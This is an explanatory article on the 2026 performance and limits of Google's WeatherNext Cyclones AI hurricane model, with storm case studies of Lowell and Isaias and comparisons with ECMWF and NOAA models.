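WeatherNext Cyclones doesn't predict storm surge. The outputs that Alet and colleagues list don't include sea level, waves or river levels. To estimate surge, a forecaster has to put the storm's track, winds and size into a separate model that includes the shape of the coast and the depth of the water offshore.

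The ensemble could still help forecast surge flooding, because each member predicts a storm's track, size and arrival time together. A bay might flood badly only if a large storm passes to its west at high tide. Running a surge model on each member would show how often those conditions coincide, which separate percentages for each one wouldn't. But running it 1,000 times could take far more computing than the storm forecasts themselves.

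The model does predict rain, as a six-hour total for each cell of its 28 km grid. But a steep valley can get several times its cell's average while the coast a few kilometres away stays fairly dry, so the average doesn't show planners that the valley's residents are the ones who need to leave.

The model also learned rainfall from ERA5, which is less reliable for rain than for most other weather. Sun and colleagues attribute this to ERA5's coarse grid and its lack of directly relevant observations, and suggest training AI models further on observation-based rainfall data. Flooding also depends on how wet the ground is and how quickly rivers carry the water away, so a planner deciding whether to evacuate a valley would need a flood model even if the rainfall forecast were good.

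## The 2026 season: a second year of live forecasts

WeatherNext Cyclones again led the published track scores in its second live season, but most of the storms it forecast were in the Pacific. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, tends to favour hurricanes there and to strengthen the wind shear that suppresses them in the Atlantic. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counted 10 named storms in the Atlantic, only one of which, Isaias, became a hurricane. An average Atlantic season has 14 named storms and seven hurricanes. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes, eight of them major, according to NOAA figures in Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026).

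### The scores so far

James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief who kept a tally in 2025, kept another in 2026. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) published his averages for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific up to 6 September. WeatherNext Cyclones had the lowest track errors of all the guidance he compared, and its errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days.

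The station wrote that the model was beating all other publicly available track guidance, but the figures don't support so broad a claim. Franklin's comparison leaves out both of ECMWF's models, the physics-based one and the AI one. ECMWF's AI model had smaller track errors than the official forecast in 2025, which makes it the rival most likely to come close.

The 30% also comes from an unusual mix of storms. The Atlantic's first hurricane formed on 7 October, the latest date since satellite records began, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). The September scores therefore include no Atlantic hurricanes. Five-day forecasts are scored only for storms that last at least five days, so most of those forecasts were probably for Pacific storms.

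The model had already done best in the eastern Pacific in 2025, when its five-day track error there was 22% smaller than the official forecast's. In the Atlantic, its error was 3% larger. The new figure confirms the eastern Pacific result but is little evidence of whether the model's five-day forecasts have improved in the Atlantic.

WeatherNext Cyclones' intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and the consensus aid HCCA did better than both. HCCA also had smaller intensity errors than the model in the eastern Pacific in 2025, at one, three and five days. HCCA corrects its component models' biases as the season goes on. WeatherNext Cyclones' networks stay fixed until the developers retrain them, although Local 10 wrote in 2025 that AI models learn from their mistakes and correct on the fly.

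By mid-October the ranking for track forecasts had not changed. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported that the model was still ahead of the official forecast in both oceans, according to Franklin's preliminary figures. The official scores for 2026 will probably appear next spring, since the NHC published its 2025 report at the end of March. They will cover 30 named storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, plus any that formed in the central Pacific. Only one of the 11 hurricanes in the two main basins was in the Atlantic, so the season provides very little evidence of how well the model forecasts strong Atlantic storms.

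### Hurricane Lowell and the value of a steady forecast

Hurricane Lowell reached Category 5 in the Pacific and then passed close to Kauai and Niihau, in western Hawaii, in early September. In the three days before its closest approach, its track shifted far enough east to threaten both islands with a direct hit.

On the afternoon of Sunday 6 September, Lowell had winds of 105 knots and was moving almost due north. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Lowell Discussion Number 44* (2026), Philippe Papin reported that the guidance had moved east again, with GDMI, HCCA and the HAFS models on the eastern side. He shifted the official track "a little more eastward", and the NHC issued a hurricane watch for the two islands.

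Tropical-storm conditions were due on the islands on Monday afternoon, so the hurricane watch gave residents less than 24 hours' notice, rather than the 48 hours the NHC aims for. The islands were also under a tropical storm warning, but that kind of warning describes a lesser danger. Forecasters recognised the risk of hurricane winds late, even with the season's best track model.

Franklin found that WeatherNext Cyclones had much lower track errors for Lowell than its nearest competitor or the official forecast. But he also compared successive forecasts of Lowell's position at the time of closest approach. The model's positions zigzagged before settling on an eastward trend over the weekend, while the official ones moved steadily east. He judged that the official forecast had converged on the right track sooner and was more consistent about timing.

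The two findings are compatible because the first averages every forecast made during the storm's life, while the second concerns the single moment that mattered most to Hawaii. A model can also have the smaller average error and still be harder to use. Suppose a storm will end up at a certain point, and four successive forecasts place it this far west of there:

| Forecast | Model (miles west) | Official forecast (miles west) |
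|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 90 |
| Second | 20 | 70 |
| Third | 70 | 45 |
| Fourth | 0 | 15 |

The model's average error is 45 miles, compared with 55 for the official forecast. But the model's predicted position moves back and forth by a total of 190 miles, while the official one moves 75 miles in one direction. A coastal mayor following the model would prepare for a hit after the second forecast, stop after the third and start again after the fourth, whereas someone following the official forecast would see the danger grow each time.

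Forecasters don't know in advance which jumps are real, so they often move the official track only part of the way towards a model's new position. WPLG Local 10 compared this to a pilot who doesn't change altitude at the first bump but does if the turbulence continues.

The drawback is that when the jump is real, the official forecast lags behind the model for a cycle or two. The NHC accepts this lag, which may explain part of the model's lead in the 2026 track scores, though the averages can't show how much.

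Chance differences between ensemble members explain only small jumps in the average position from one forecast to the next. If the members' east–west positions have a standard deviation of 100 nautical miles, the average of 50 independent members has a random error of about 14 nautical miles, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of members. Two successive averages would typically differ by about 20 nautical miles by chance. Larger swings have to come from new starting data or the model's response to them.

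WeatherNext Cyclones may be more prone to such swings than a physics-based ensemble, because all its members start from the same analysis. If the analysis misplaces the low-pressure area steering a storm, every member starts with the same error, and their forecasts all shift together when the next analysis corrects it. Adding more members would then not make the forecasts much steadier.

### Hurricane Isaias and the Florida Panhandle

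Isaias formed in the southwestern Gulf on 6 October, a little over three days before it hit Florida. The physics-based models favoured a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore near Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models favoured a stronger, faster one that would hit Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. A forecaster who relied on the wrong group would have misjudged the storm's landfall location, strength and arrival time.

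The official forecast started between the two and moved east. Isaias made landfall near Destin at about 8:30 pm Central time on 9 October, with winds of about 90 knots (105 mph). The table shows how the forecast developed. The first row comes from Atmostorm's *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026), a summary of NHC advisories. The next two come from EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026), and the last from the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026):

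| Forecast issued (Central time) | Hours before landfall | Official track | Coastal alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October, 4 am | 64.5 | Near Mobile, Alabama, by Saturday 10 October | |
| 7 October, 10 am | 58.5 | Farther east, but still west of GDMI and HCCA | Watches |
| 7 October, 10 pm | 46.5 | More weight on GDMI and HCCA | Warnings |
| 8 October, 4 am | 40.5 | Very close to the previous track | Hurricane warning from Mississippi to the Panhandle |

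In the last of these forecasts, Papin noted that the physics-based models still predicted a track farther west than the AI models did. He leaned towards GDMI and HCCA, which he called "our best performing track guidance this year".

A straight line between his forecast positions crosses the coast near the Alabama-Florida border at about 9:30 pm on 9 October, within about an hour of the actual landfall but roughly 65 miles too far west. A cautious official track had helped with Lowell but made the forecast for Isaias less accurate, since following the AI models more closely would have put the forecast landfall nearer to Destin.

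The error mattered less than it might have, because warnings extend beyond the predicted landfall point. The hurricane warning covered about 200 miles of coast, from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the eastern edge of Bay County, Florida, with Destin well inside it.

HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina, compared the ensembles after the storm, and Lowry published its results. HurriLab used the fair energy score, which adapts CRPS to positions on a map and does not favor large ensembles for their size. Lower scores are better.

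Google's model scored best at every lead time, followed by ECMWF's AI ensemble and NOAA's newer one. The two centres' physics-based ensembles did much worse, with track errors more than double their five-year average. Three days ahead, Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and its predicted location was the closest. The physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least 24 hours later than it happened.

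A timing error of a day can be as harmful as an error in location. Officials had ordered evacuations in seven Florida counties by the afternoon of 8 October, as Wood reported in *Officials have ordered evacuations along the Gulf coast in seven counties* (2026). The storm made landfall about 29 hours later. If they had expected the storm 24 hours later and given the same notice, the orders would have come only five hours before landfall, when strong winds would probably have made the roads dangerous.

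On the morning of landfall, some homeowners in Navarre Beach, about 20 miles west of Destin, were leaving and others were staying, according to WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026).

The model did less well on the storm's strength. Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, said the centre's blended forecast had been better on intensity (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Early on 8 October, when Isaias had winds of 70 knots, the official forecast predicted that they would peak at 95 knots and be 90 knots as the storm approached the coast. The actual peak was about 105 knots (120 mph), and Isaias was briefly a major hurricane, but the official forecast of its strength near the coast was very good.

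HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, knows these models well but is not impartial about them. He led the NHC's adoption of AI forecasts as its science officer and started the company in June 2026. While at the NHC, he warned against judging a model by one storm, and a Google DeepMind representative gave a similar warning after Hurricane Melissa, KION reported. Isaias is good evidence that the AI models were right in a case where they clearly disagreed with the physics-based ones, but it is only one case.

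### ECMWF's correction for weak storms

ECMWF's AI model is the most obvious competitor in forecasting storm tracks, but its intensity forecasts were no better than a simple baseline in 2025. In August 2026, Maier-Gerber and colleagues described a correction that predicts the error in the global model's storm forecasts without changing the model.

The correction takes a finished forecast's track and intensity, along with maps of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure-level height around the storm. One part uses decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Each new tree reduces the errors left by the earlier ones. The other part is a neural network that looks for patterns in the maps. Together they estimate the forecast's error. If the model predicts 70 knots and the correction estimates that this is 30 knots too low, the new forecast is 100 knots.

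The researchers trained the system on storms from 2016 to 2024, gave extra weight to rapid intensification and kept 2025 for the test:

| Measure, 2025 storms worldwide | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average wind error | About three times as large | About 11 knots |
| Average bias | −29 knots | −2 knots |
| Average wind error in rapid intensification | About 70 knots | About 23 knots |

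With the bias nearly gone, the remaining errors were a mix of overestimates and underestimates. The corrected model was statistically indistinguishable from WeatherNext Cyclones in overall accuracy, and both were about as accurate as the official forecast in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific. An error of 23 knots during rapid intensification is still enough to put a hurricane in the wrong category.

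These results are from past storms, and the correction was not yet used routinely in live forecasting in 2026. ECMWF tried a prototype on Hurricane Fausto in July, and the corrected forecasts followed the storm's strengthening closely. But the researchers had trained the correction only on the AI model's single forecast, while forecasters rely more on the ensemble. WPLG Local 10 therefore advised readers to remain wary for the rest of the season when ECMWF's AI ensemble predicted weak storms.

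Maier-Gerber and colleagues plan to train a version for the ensemble, run it in real time and evaluate it with specialists such as those at Météo-France. The correction does not directly use satellite images or ocean heat, which could help with the hardest cases. If the correction works as well on live storms as it did on those of 2025, forecasters will have a second AI system, from a public institution, that predicts both track and intensity well.

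### NOAA's AI models and WeatherNext 3

NOAA's AI ensemble went into service in December 2025, so 2026 was its first hurricane season. The agency's AI global model uses about 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart, according to Local 10. During Isaias, NOAA's AI ensemble predicted the track much better than its physics-based ensemble, though not as well as Google's or ECMWF's AI systems.

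On 3 September 2026, Google launched a newer model, WeatherNext 3, and put it into Search, Gemini, Maps and its cloud service, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). A week later, the Weather Lab website was showing an experimental ensemble of 64 cyclone forecasts from WeatherNext 3. The older system also produced 64 forecasts at a time, but Google kept only 50 of them.

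It is too early to tell whether the new model forecasts cyclones better. HurriLab found that the current versions of Google's cyclone model were practically tied during Isaias, and detecting a difference between them would take many more storms.

In 2026, an NHC forecaster could compare AI forecasts from Google, ECMWF and NOAA with the physics-based global models, the HAFS regional models and the consensus aids. But AI models can share the same errors because they are trained on much of the same historical data. In 2023, the early AI models all underestimated storms' strength. The three AI models all correctly forecast an eastern track for Isaias, but because they are similar, their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would have been.

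### Relying on a company's model

As WeatherNext Cyclones becomes more useful, forecasters have more to lose if Google withdraws it. The NHC receives the live forecasts under a research agreement and did not have them for the first storms of the 2025 season. If Google stopped supplying them mid-season, the NHC would lose one of its two best track aids.

The open release provides some protection, because the NHC or another centre could run the published version itself. The centre would need engineers, hardware and time for testing, so it would have to prepare before the supply stopped. The release came four weeks before WeatherNext 3, and unless Google publishes its later models too, a public copy will gradually fall behind the company's own.

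Forecasters would also have ECMWF's and NOAA's AI ensembles, which, judging by Isaias, would preserve much of the improvement in track forecasts. The loss would be greater for intensity forecasts until ECMWF's correction is running live.

The NHC deals with the problem by not relying on any single model. Brennan told Meszaros that every storm brings different challenges, which is "why we take that consensus approach and use that blend of the best models". His staff also give Google DeepMind regular feedback on the model. Google did not respond to NPR's questions for that article, so the open release remains its most concrete answer to concerns about access.

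Michael Lowry told Meszaros that developers can update AI models within months or weeks, while physics-based models get a new version once a year at best. Frequent updates bring improvements sooner, but forecasters trust a model because of its record, and each new version makes that record a weaker guide to future performance. In September 2025, for example, Google replaced the program that identifies storms in the model's maps, yet forecasts from before and after the change appear under the same label, GDMI.

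### Who pays for the observations

Google depends on public weather services at least as much as those services depend on it. WeatherNext Cyclones can't start a forecast without ECMWF's analysis, which comes from a physics-based model and observations that governments largely pay for. It was also trained on storm records that public agencies compiled. Seasons like 2026 could still make physics-based models look like a waste of public money, because they need supercomputers and their ensembles missed Isaias badly.

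The forecasts for Isaias also relied on public aircraft. The NHC upgraded the storm to a hurricane after an Air Force Reserve crew dropped an instrument into it and measured strong winds. Radar on a NOAA aircraft then showed that the storm was becoming more upright despite the wind shear. Papin used this to judge how much Isaias would strengthen.

Brennan also said that intensity errors are about half what they were at the time of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and he credited better models and better data from satellites and aircraft.

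If governments cut those observations, the AI model would still produce a forecast every six hours, but from a less accurate starting point. Scientists might be slow to notice the forecasts getting worse, because they would also have poorer best tracks to score them against.

### Trusting a forecast without a reason

Another concern is that the model gives no physical reasons for its forecasts. Lowry told Meszaros that forecasters don't know why such a model gets a forecast right or wrong. Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami said this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable", though he considers the model's rapid rise to first place impressive.

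In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett expected research on explaining AI forecasts to give a more complete answer in a few years. Until then, he wanted experts to keep weighing the models against one another. His answer to whether AI would replace human forecasters was "a resounding 'no'". Lowry isn't worried about that either and calls AI a boon for the profession.

Papin's discussion of 8 October shows how forecasters currently combine physical reasoning with model guidance. He explained the expected turn towards the coast by high pressure building from the east and a trough approaching from the west. He could not tell from those features how far east Isaias would go, so he used GDMI and HCCA because of their results earlier in the season.

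Choosing between models by their past scores is reasonable, and the physics-based models were wrong about Isaias even though forecasters can inspect how they produce a forecast. The method is weakest for unusual storms, when past scores are a poor guide and forecasters most need to know why the models disagree.
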